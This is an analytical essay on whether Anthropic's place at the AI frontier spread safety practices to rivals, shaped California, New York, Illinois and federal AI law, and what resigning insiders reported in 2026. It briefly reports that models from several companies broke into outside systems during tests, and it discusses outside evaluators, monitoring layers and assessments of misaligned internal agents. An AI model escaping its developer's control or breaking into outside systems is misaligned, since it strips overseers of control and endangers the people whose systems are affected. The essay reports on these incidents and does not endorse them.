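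The law makes it even harder to attribute rivals' risk reports to Anthropic's influence. Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what California expects in quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and with the safety reports described in the EU's code of practice. A company that has already written these could publish a similar document with little extra work. Stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence would be a rival adopting something like the Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that the company grades itself against, because these rules have no obvious equivalent.

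Disclosure has also spread in the opposite direction. Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing its record of pretraining loss, which suggests that even a company without a reputation for caution can set an example just by publishing something that would make a competitor look secretive by comparison.

### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

Amodei believes recruits spread Anthropic's practices by telling the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it is implicit and decentralised.

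For Amodei's account to be true, recruits with an offer from a rival must have chosen Anthropic because of a safety practice and told the rival so. Someone at the rival with enough authority must then have changed something as a result. Outsiders can observe only some of these steps. Amodei does not name a practice, a company or a date, so nobody can check the last step against a rival's record.

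*OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) provides independent evidence that people moved. It describes a one-sided contest in which Anthropic was hiring top engineers from both companies. But it also reports that rivals tried to keep their researchers with very high pay and strict non-compete agreements. A company that does this is responding to departures without copying the safety practice that may have caused them. Engineers may also have moved for better models, more valuable shares or colleagues they liked.

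The employees' letter in August is better evidence that staff at frontier companies care about safety, because more than a thousand of them signed it. Mowshowitz stresses that they asked for preparations to make coordination possible, not for an immediate slowdown. Their employers may listen to such requests for fear of losing staff, which would make Amodei's mechanism more plausible. It would also mean that existing employees can apply the pressure without Anthropic recruiting anyone.

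Exit surveys could test whether competition for recruits spreads safety practices between companies. If Amodei is right, companies that lose candidates over a specific practice should adopt it sooner than companies that lose candidates for other reasons. Researchers would also have to ask about practices Anthropic has given up, such as its pause commitment, which recruits can no longer cite as a reason for joining. If competition for recruits does spread safety practices, dropping a well-known commitment removes some of the pressure on competitors to adopt them.

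### Influence from outside the frontier

Evaluators and academics helped create most of the practices Anthropic is said to have spread. METR proposed safety frameworks, and both METR and outside researchers argued for earlier and deeper access to models well before Amodei's September essay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws on their work to explain why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company before release, and the danger may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

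METR had already persuaded four companies to give it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, without a public pledge from any of them. It used this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment began on 16 February, eight days before Anthropic announced its Risk Reports. Google and Meta took part, although neither has announced embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

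Outsiders have also affected Anthropic's published work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's first Risk Report and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version as METR's revised review anticipated. This is a small change to one document, but the link between outside criticism and a company's text is easier to trace than anything in Amodei's account of recruitment.

On this evidence, outside bodies have changed company practice on frameworks at least as much as Anthropic has, but they have had less effect than Anthropic on the use of embedded evaluators. Researchers asked for deeper access for years but received only limited amounts, whereas Altman promised far more on the same day a competitor did. A frontier company can apparently make a rival act quickly on an idea that outsiders have already developed.

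The two kinds of influence also depend on each other. METR needs companies to give it access, and Anthropic needed a credible evaluator for its pledge to mean anything. A fair estimate of what Anthropic's place at the frontier adds would therefore start from what METR had already obtained from four companies in February, and count only the further access that rivals granted because of Anthropic's example.

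## Influence on governments

The chance to influence policy may be the most valuable thing a careful company gets from being at the frontier. Anthropic says it has used that chance in three states and in Washington. Letters, official analyses and leaked drafts show part of what it asked for, so those requests can be compared with the results.

### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate plan before any harm occurred. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance.

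On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as written. It wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a weak plan would count against the developer in court. Anthropic also asked the legislature to remove the proposed new agency from the bill, give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and exclude contractors from the whistleblower protections. Its promise to support the bill applied only if the legislature adopted every amendment it requested.

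The committee passed a heavily amended bill on 15 August. Six days later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between its own version and the original. The amendments removed the agency and greatly reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred, but did not change the reporting deadline or the whistleblower rules in the way Anthropic wanted. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this".

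Anthropic almost certainly had some influence here, since it made specific requests and the legislature granted many of them within a month. But Google and Meta had also sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI said that regulation belonged to the federal government, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

But the changes Anthropic won weakened the bill. Anthropic argued that a narrower bill would attract broader support. Narrowing it could have been good for safety if that had produced a law, but the opponents still objected. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems with the amended bill, and three days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Newsom to veto it. He did, even though 82 percent of California voters supported the bill's core provisions in a poll cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.

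Anthropic did better than its competitors on the use test, but still not very well. It told the governor that a company like itself could afford to comply, which undercut the industry's main complaint, but it did not ask him to sign.

### SB 53 and the claim of a key role

Wiener tried again in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that September. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic "played a key role" in the law when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. He adds that Anthropic argued for a stronger bill and was "not the limiting factor" in its strength.

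Official documents give most of the credit to others. The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign that the groups led with Wiener. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits a report by academics and other experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing the earlier bill, and does not credit any AI company.

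Anthropic is the only frontier developer named as a supporter of the bill in the analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) prepared for a hearing on 11 September. Two business groups opposed the bill outright, and three more opposed it unless it was amended.

That analysis also shows how much the bill had been weakened since the same committee first approved it by ten votes to none. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A company must have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as a large developer, so the new maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

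The amended text is dated 5 September, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September. The endorsement asked for three future improvements: a better way to decide which models to cover, more detail about companies' tests, and a power for regulators to update the rules. This supports Amodei's statement that Anthropic wanted a stronger law. But the endorsement did not ask the legislature to restore the audits or the larger fine, though Anthropic may have done so in private.

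#### How closely the law matches Anthropic's earlier requests

Anthropic's influence may be easier to see in the text. Several parts of SB 53 resemble what the company had requested for the 2024 bill:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers decide what their safety plans contain | Developers must follow their frameworks, but the law sets no particular standard |
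| No new agency to define standards | Incident reports go to the existing Office of Emergency Services |
| 15 days to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower rules cover employees only | Contractors removed |
| Developers publish redacted plans and keep full copies for five years | Developers keep the unredacted information for five years |
| A weak plan counts against a developer after a catastrophe | No such rule among the bill's listed provisions |

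Specific matches like these are better evidence of influence than a general resemblance. But they don't distinguish Anthropic's influence from the rest of the industry's, because opponents of SB 53 also wanted a lighter law and the legislature removed contractors from the bill to satisfy them.

The missing item is the one Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. In its August letter to Newsom, the company warned that under a transparency-only law, companies could declare very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval. Under SB 53, the state can punish a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that without such a law, companies might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its own pause commitment less than six months later.

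Anthropic and its rivals may have contributed most to SB 53 before anyone drafted it. According to a release from Wiener's office, published by the California State Senate, the bill turns the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Companies had already shown that they could write safety frameworks, so legislators could require them without inventing them. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the first, although the academics' report independently recommended transparency.

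OpenAI's position is harder to establish. GovTech lists OpenAI and Meta among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. But *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that an OpenAI letter to Newsom warned of duplicated rules without naming the bill. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased and Meta called the law "a positive step", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Much of the open opposition came from trade associations, through which a company can oppose a bill without being named.

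Complying with SB 53 would require little change from Anthropic, since by its own account the law formalised what it and other frontier companies already did. The political risk was more serious, so SB 53 passes the use test on political grounds. It also provides some support on the attribution test, but the public record cannot support the claim of "a key role". SB 53 came while the pause commitment was still in force, so it cannot be a benefit of dropping that commitment.

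### New York and Illinois

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Anthropic also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He doesn't say what the company asked for in either state or what changed as a result.

New York's law resembles California's. It was awaiting the governor's signature in October 2025, when MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in two large states might be harder for Congress to override. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic told California in 2024 that a 72-hour deadline would distract people from dealing with the incident. If Anthropic supported the New York bill with that deadline, it accepted a rule it had opposed, which is mild evidence of use.

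Illinois went further than California. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had removed a requirement of this kind from SB 53. If legislators or the bill's sponsors confirmed that Anthropic's support had been decisive, Illinois would be a better example of the company's influence than California. Amodei's statement is the only evidence available, so the result of the attribution test is unknown for both laws.

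### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

By mid-2026 the federal government was taking more interest in frontier models. An executive order in June disclaimed any licensing requirement but called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

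That same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous models. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The evaluators could be a public agency or private bodies that the government authorised, inspected and held to standards. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

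Anthropic's proposal for a law that could be used to block its own products looks like a smaller sacrifice after 12 June, because the government had shown that it could already stop a model without an outside assessment or a formal process for judging safety. A statutory process that limits officials' discretion might give Anthropic more protection than it had before. The proposal could still be sincere and good for safety, but it is weaker evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices.

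Amodei describes another way a frontier company can influence policy. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws proved to governments that AI models were strategically important. That is plausible, and no company behind the frontier could have provided the proof. However, officials were alarmed by the danger itself, and a rival would probably have alarmed them some months later by building a similar model, so only the earlier warning can count as a gain.

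The withdrawal also shows that governments can influence frontier companies. Stan writes that no company had done more to warn the public about its technology, or had those warnings turned against it so brutally. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk. A government can threaten a frontier company's sales, and the larger those sales are, the more the company may hesitate to contradict officials. University researchers don't face this threat because they have no flagship product for the Commerce Department to withdraw.

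### The White House accord

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's 12 September proposal for an industry-wide slowdown, saying it would be a gift to China, and on 14 September called its premise a "sick conspiracy".

Trump nonetheless hosted AI executives on 29 September to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should establish:

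1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

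The third layer is a weaker form of the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants, and the accord omits his central request, a slower pace. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests, and the first layer addresses exactly that failure. Those incidents probably led to the accord, though Amodei may have helped to get outside evaluators included in it.

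Whether the accord made anyone safer depends on what would have happened without it. Trump opposed new AI rules, so the alternative may have been no federal action at all, and even a voluntary accord would be a small improvement on that. But it would be a loss if it gave Congress an excuse to wait. On the day of the accord, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Signing required little of Anthropic, which had made a stronger commitment on evaluators two weeks earlier.

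### The leaked federal bill

A bill that a company writes itself is unusually good evidence of how the company uses its access. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes further terms of the draft.

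| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, with standards or licensing | Required, but they certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden, with exceptions such as child safety | Overridden in much the same way |
| States' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not specifically removed | Removed from legislatures and courts |
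| Federal power to block a model | Easier to use, in Hashim's judgement | Commerce Department must win a case in federal court |
| Company security, escaped models and automated research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could seek to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to make its case separately from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

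Critics objected to nearly every part of this process. Calvin, general counsel of Encode, pointed out that the court had to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it was under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Others complained that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards, so that only Congress could strengthen the rules once the states had lost their power to do so.

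Anthropic's earlier statements support some of these criticisms. In 2025 it said that regulators should be able to update rules as AI advanced. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that private evaluators follow standards and be subject to government inspection, and he listed automated research among the risks that could justify blocking a model. The draft is weaker on all three points. It would also have overridden much of the three state laws that he said Anthropic had helped to pass.

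#### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft translated the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything it wanted. He gave a separate answer to each main criticism:

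- On state law, Anthropic believed that Congress should override states only in return for a very strong federal standard. It would rewrite the draft to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.
- On blocking models, the power was substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. Export controls and other national security powers would remain.
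- On the size of the risk, the thresholds came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.

He also explained that some members of Congress would support a bill only if it limited regulation somewhere. That reasonably explains why a federal bill might have to override some state laws, but not why Anthropic's draft conceded more than the FRONTIER Act, which already offered those members similar limits on the states. A negotiator who wants strict rules would normally start by asking for stricter rules than those in the existing bill.

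Fear of arbitrary government is a better explanation. The Commerce Department had withdrawn Anthropic's models four months earlier, and Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks the remedy is wrong. He argues that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to stop a model before defending its decision in court. He notes that officials can get a temporary order without giving notice even for ordinary workplace dangers.

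The leaked draft counts against Anthropic on the use test. Hashim points out that the summer's incidents had made strong legislation more feasible. Anthropic had privileged access to lawmakers at that time, and used it to offer terms that would have protected its own products from state and federal intervention. The evidence is mixed, because the draft's security provisions would also have burdened Anthropic, but the parts about who could stop a dangerous model mattered most to the argument for having influence.

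### The principles of 30 November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control how fast the frontier advances. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and says obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits.

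This is a large change from the draft on state law, and it may also burden Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A common rule would also delay its rivals, which makes the rule easier for Anthropic to support. But METR's estimates suggest that AI has been greatly accelerating Anthropic's research, so a long wait might slow it more than a competitor that gets less help from its models.

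An essay commits Anthropic to less than a bill does, and the company's June proposal was stronger than the text it later showed to Congress. Its next draft bill will therefore be a better test of its position than the principles, particularly if members of Congress ask it to trade away the states' powers again.

### Whether the influence required a frontier place

People without frontier models influenced the change between October and November. Advocates such as Calvin and Bullock criticised the wording on state law, and within three days of publication Cimino conceded that it was "not precise enough". The midterm elections and the research on AI's acceleration also came between the leak and the essay, so critics may not deserve credit for all five principles. On state law, though, a specific objection was followed by a public concession and then a new position, which is as clear a sequence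 as any in Anthropic's record of influencing governments.

KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes Encode as one of the main drivers of a coalition of more than 20 groups that supported California's SB 53. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* finds that the academics' report "clearly informed" the drafting. Campaigners kept the issue alive after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, and the academics gave him a reason to sign SB 53. Anthropic told legislators from experience that a company covered by the law could afford to obey it, which neither group could do.

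Former and current employees have had less effect on legislation. Hashim lists their warnings, along with the escaped models, among the reasons AI safety had become politically important by October. The warnings carried weight partly because the employees had worked at the frontier, but this did not depend on their employers staying there.

Outsiders have also had failures. The 2024 bill did not become law, even though most Californians supported it. The Team Human movement began only this autumn. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as demanding an international agreement to slow AI. Such an agreement is much harder to achieve than a state disclosure law.

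Anthropic's particular contribution in California depended on its being a large developer, but a large developer in fifth place could have given the same testimony. Meta and xAI were invited to the White House and signed the accord although their models trailed the leaders', and Nvidia signed as a chipmaker. A company several months behind would probably still have been included, so the fear of losing influence in Washington is a much better reason to avoid leaving the industry than to avoid a short pause.

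## What insiders and critics report

The frontier argument assumes that people who care about safety can steer a company that is also trying to beat its competitors. Employees may see how the company makes its decisions, while outsiders see only the released model or revised policy. Several employees spoke publicly in 2026, many of them as they resigned.

### Departures from OpenAI

Jan Leike co-led the team to which OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

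Leike had first-hand knowledge because he ran the team that was short of resources. But he joined Anthropic that month, which gave him some interest in making OpenAI look worse. Fortune's report that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests supports his account, though its anonymous sources may have been his own colleagues.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had quit by early October 2026. In The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He thinks this method will fail once AI agents act on their own, and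 wants laboratories to have backup systems against human error, like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. In an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he told Simon (2026) that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also just cancelled its latest model after finding safety problems in testing, so tests could still stop a launch. But Robinson objects to relying on tests to catch each problem as it appears, and cancelling a model doesn't address that objection. He blames habits more than missing rules, so his testimony is more relevant to how OpenAI carries out its commitments than to whether it should have relaxed them.

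### Departures from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 in a post on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. The 27-year-old researcher had spent about three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had helped build the capabilities he now feared. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticised both companies. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that they accepted the frontier argument and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

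Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners. He had worked there for only four months, so he arrived after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still holds OpenAI equity, but he was at least as critical of OpenAI.

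*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Later that month, Amodei said in a television interview that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, reports that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately.

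Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team and quit in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes Anthropic's founding premise as sincere and credits the company with real sacrifices, including its latest training delay. But Zarkesh writes that employees who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

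Zarkesh also thinks the argument distorts how Anthropic sees other companies. If its staff viewed OpenAI more charitably, they would find it harder to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds, so they have a reason to stay pessimistic about OpenAI. Coxon similarly told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". If they are right, Anthropic may overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals and reject a workable agreement to slow down together because it distrusts the other parties.

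Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. This supports people who remember a more cautious early plan. But Zarkesh joined when the company was more than three years old, so the earliest part of the account is probably second-hand.

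Other accounts are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before the company dropped its pause commitment. In his letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say which values or actions he meant, so it is unclear whether he was referring to the decision to drop the commitment.

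*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Staff at both companies feared that their unreleased systems were becoming too powerful to ever release safely, and suspected that their leaders were too focused on winning to care. Some wanted to halt all new training. Given the number of interviews, it is unlikely that only a few people share the worry, but readers can't check what the interviewees had seen.

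### Those who stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

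Hubinger's estimate is compatible with staying at Anthropic if he thinks his work lowers the risk, or that the risk would be higher with somebody else in his place. He offers no support for either view beyond saying that Anthropic is trying. His statement does show that a senior employee can contradict a reassuring corporate message and keep his job. That has some value, but it does not show whether he can change a decision about the next model.

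Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon explained why individuals stay in TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, saying that many colleagues shared his fears but had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. He also said that Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly, while people at OpenAI were more guarded, partly because of leaks.

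Joe Benton, whom Hubinger managed at Anthropic, left its safety team in August to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who feel trapped between leaving their work to less conscientious people and possibly taking part in enormous harm. Their dilemma applies the frontier argument to individual careers. Joining METR gave Benton a partial way out, because METR can examine frontier companies from inside without building their models.

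### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio, 2026). He admits that, because he loved his work, he minimised colleagues' warnings for years and told himself that catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix. He does not judge those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than the public, but he asks them to consider whether they are reasoning as he did.

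He argues that companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. Altman and Amodei gave the UN Security Council speeches much like his, but he says their industry has given safety research low priority and pushed relentlessly towards self-improving AI. He recognises that chief executives face pressure from shareholders and rivals. He rejects the claims that the United States must build such AI before China and that each company must build it before the others, because he thinks neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to do so safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, even though the companies ask them to.

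Bengio also offers the staff he addresses another place to work. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it lacks time and people. He therefore has an interest in recruiting these staff, and he is open about it.

His claim that no company is ready does not by itself refute the case for staying, because someone can agree that Anthropic is unprepared and still think the world is safer if its safety staff remain. The disagreement is about what the company would do without them. OpenAI's history counts against Bengio here. After both leaders of Leike's team left in 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and went on building stronger models.

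A larger departure might have a different effect, because a company can replace one researcher, perhaps with someone less worried, but would struggle to replace half its safety staff. Bengio addresses everyone at once, but each reader has to decide without knowing what the others will do. A pledge that took effect only once several hundred people had signed would fit his argument better than separate resignations.

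Some work also has to be done inside AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he was joining to help design Claude's character, which he could hardly do from an outside non-profit. LawZero's designs will protect people from other companies' models only if those companies adopt them, which is more likely if some of their own staff argue for it. Current employees can also press their leaders, as more than a thousand did in the summer's open letter. Hubinger and Marks's endorsement made Coxon's warning more credible because they still worked at Anthropic at the time.

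Coxon's case supports leaving, because Coxon drew more attention to the danger in a day than most safety staff do in a career, and Amodei called for a slower pace within a week. But OpenAI's chief scientist had already supported slowing down before Coxon posted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also points out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. None of those warnings had the same reach, so a researcher thinking of resigning shouldn't count on getting as much attention as Coxon did.

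### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Later in October, after the leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill, Nathan Calvin listed nine acts that he found hard to reconcile with the company's mission. Mowshowitz reprints the list and summarises how Amodei answered it:

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A team to design its own chips | Ordinary business, begun before he called for a slower pace |
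| 2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| 3. Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. Heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| 5. Dropping the commitment to pause | Needed for flexibility |
| 6. A weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding on internal use | Needed for flexibility |
| 7. A letter to Congress blaming Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back | Could have been handled better |
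| 8. The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
| 9. The draft bill | Could have been handled better |

Amodei replied with acts from the same year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer:

- supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws
- strict filters against biological misuse
- delaying Mythos
- publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*
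- the clash with the Pentagon
- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- publishing extensive reports on its models
- contributing 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund

Amodei and Mowshowitz mostly agree that these things happened. They disagree on the facts of Anthropic's part in SB 53, where the public record doesn't support Amodei's claim that it played a "key role", and on how much the sacrifices cost, for which Amodei gives no total. Mowshowitz accepts that the cost was substantial, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases. Export controls, for instance, also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

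Complaints 1 to 6 are about strategy. Amodei thinks a company must build quickly and keep its rules flexible to have influence, while Calvin thinks such a company accelerates the danger it warns about. Amodei's point about timing is only a partial answer, because a company that signed a computing deal before September will still use the chips afterwards, and it can cut its spending on faster research at any time.

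The three mistakes Amodei concedes all concern what Anthropic said or proposed in Washington. He took responsibility for them, though Mowshowitz reads him as thinking that the right number of mistakes is not zero. These three errors matter more than their share of the nine, because influence on policy is one of the main benefits that staying at the frontier is supposed to bring.

Only complaints 5 and 6 concern safety commitments. Amodei's list is good evidence against the view that Anthropic cares only about revenue, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to loosen those commitments. The company could have filtered biology questions, refused Chinese customers and given away stock while still keeping its promise to pause.

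### How far to trust the witnesses

People who feel ignored are more likely to resign than people who feel heard. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety researchers, and leaders ignore 10 of them at one company and 50 at the other. If five ignored researchers resign from each company and speak out, the public hears the same complaint five times about each. Zarkesh writes that not many people leave Anthropic. Employees may stay because they have influence there, or because they believe in the mission or want their shares to vest.

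Employees with shares have a financial reason to believe that their company's success is good for the world. Former employees who still hold shares stand to lose money by criticising the company, which makes their criticism more credible, but some have a new employer or cause to promote. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He worked at OpenAI and co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies.

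When AI companies warn about their own technology, people can reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking favourable regulation, as Newton (2026) notes in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Newton, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, thinks the warnings deserve attention anyway. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is harder to explain as marketing than his estimate of the danger, particularly just before a stock market listing.

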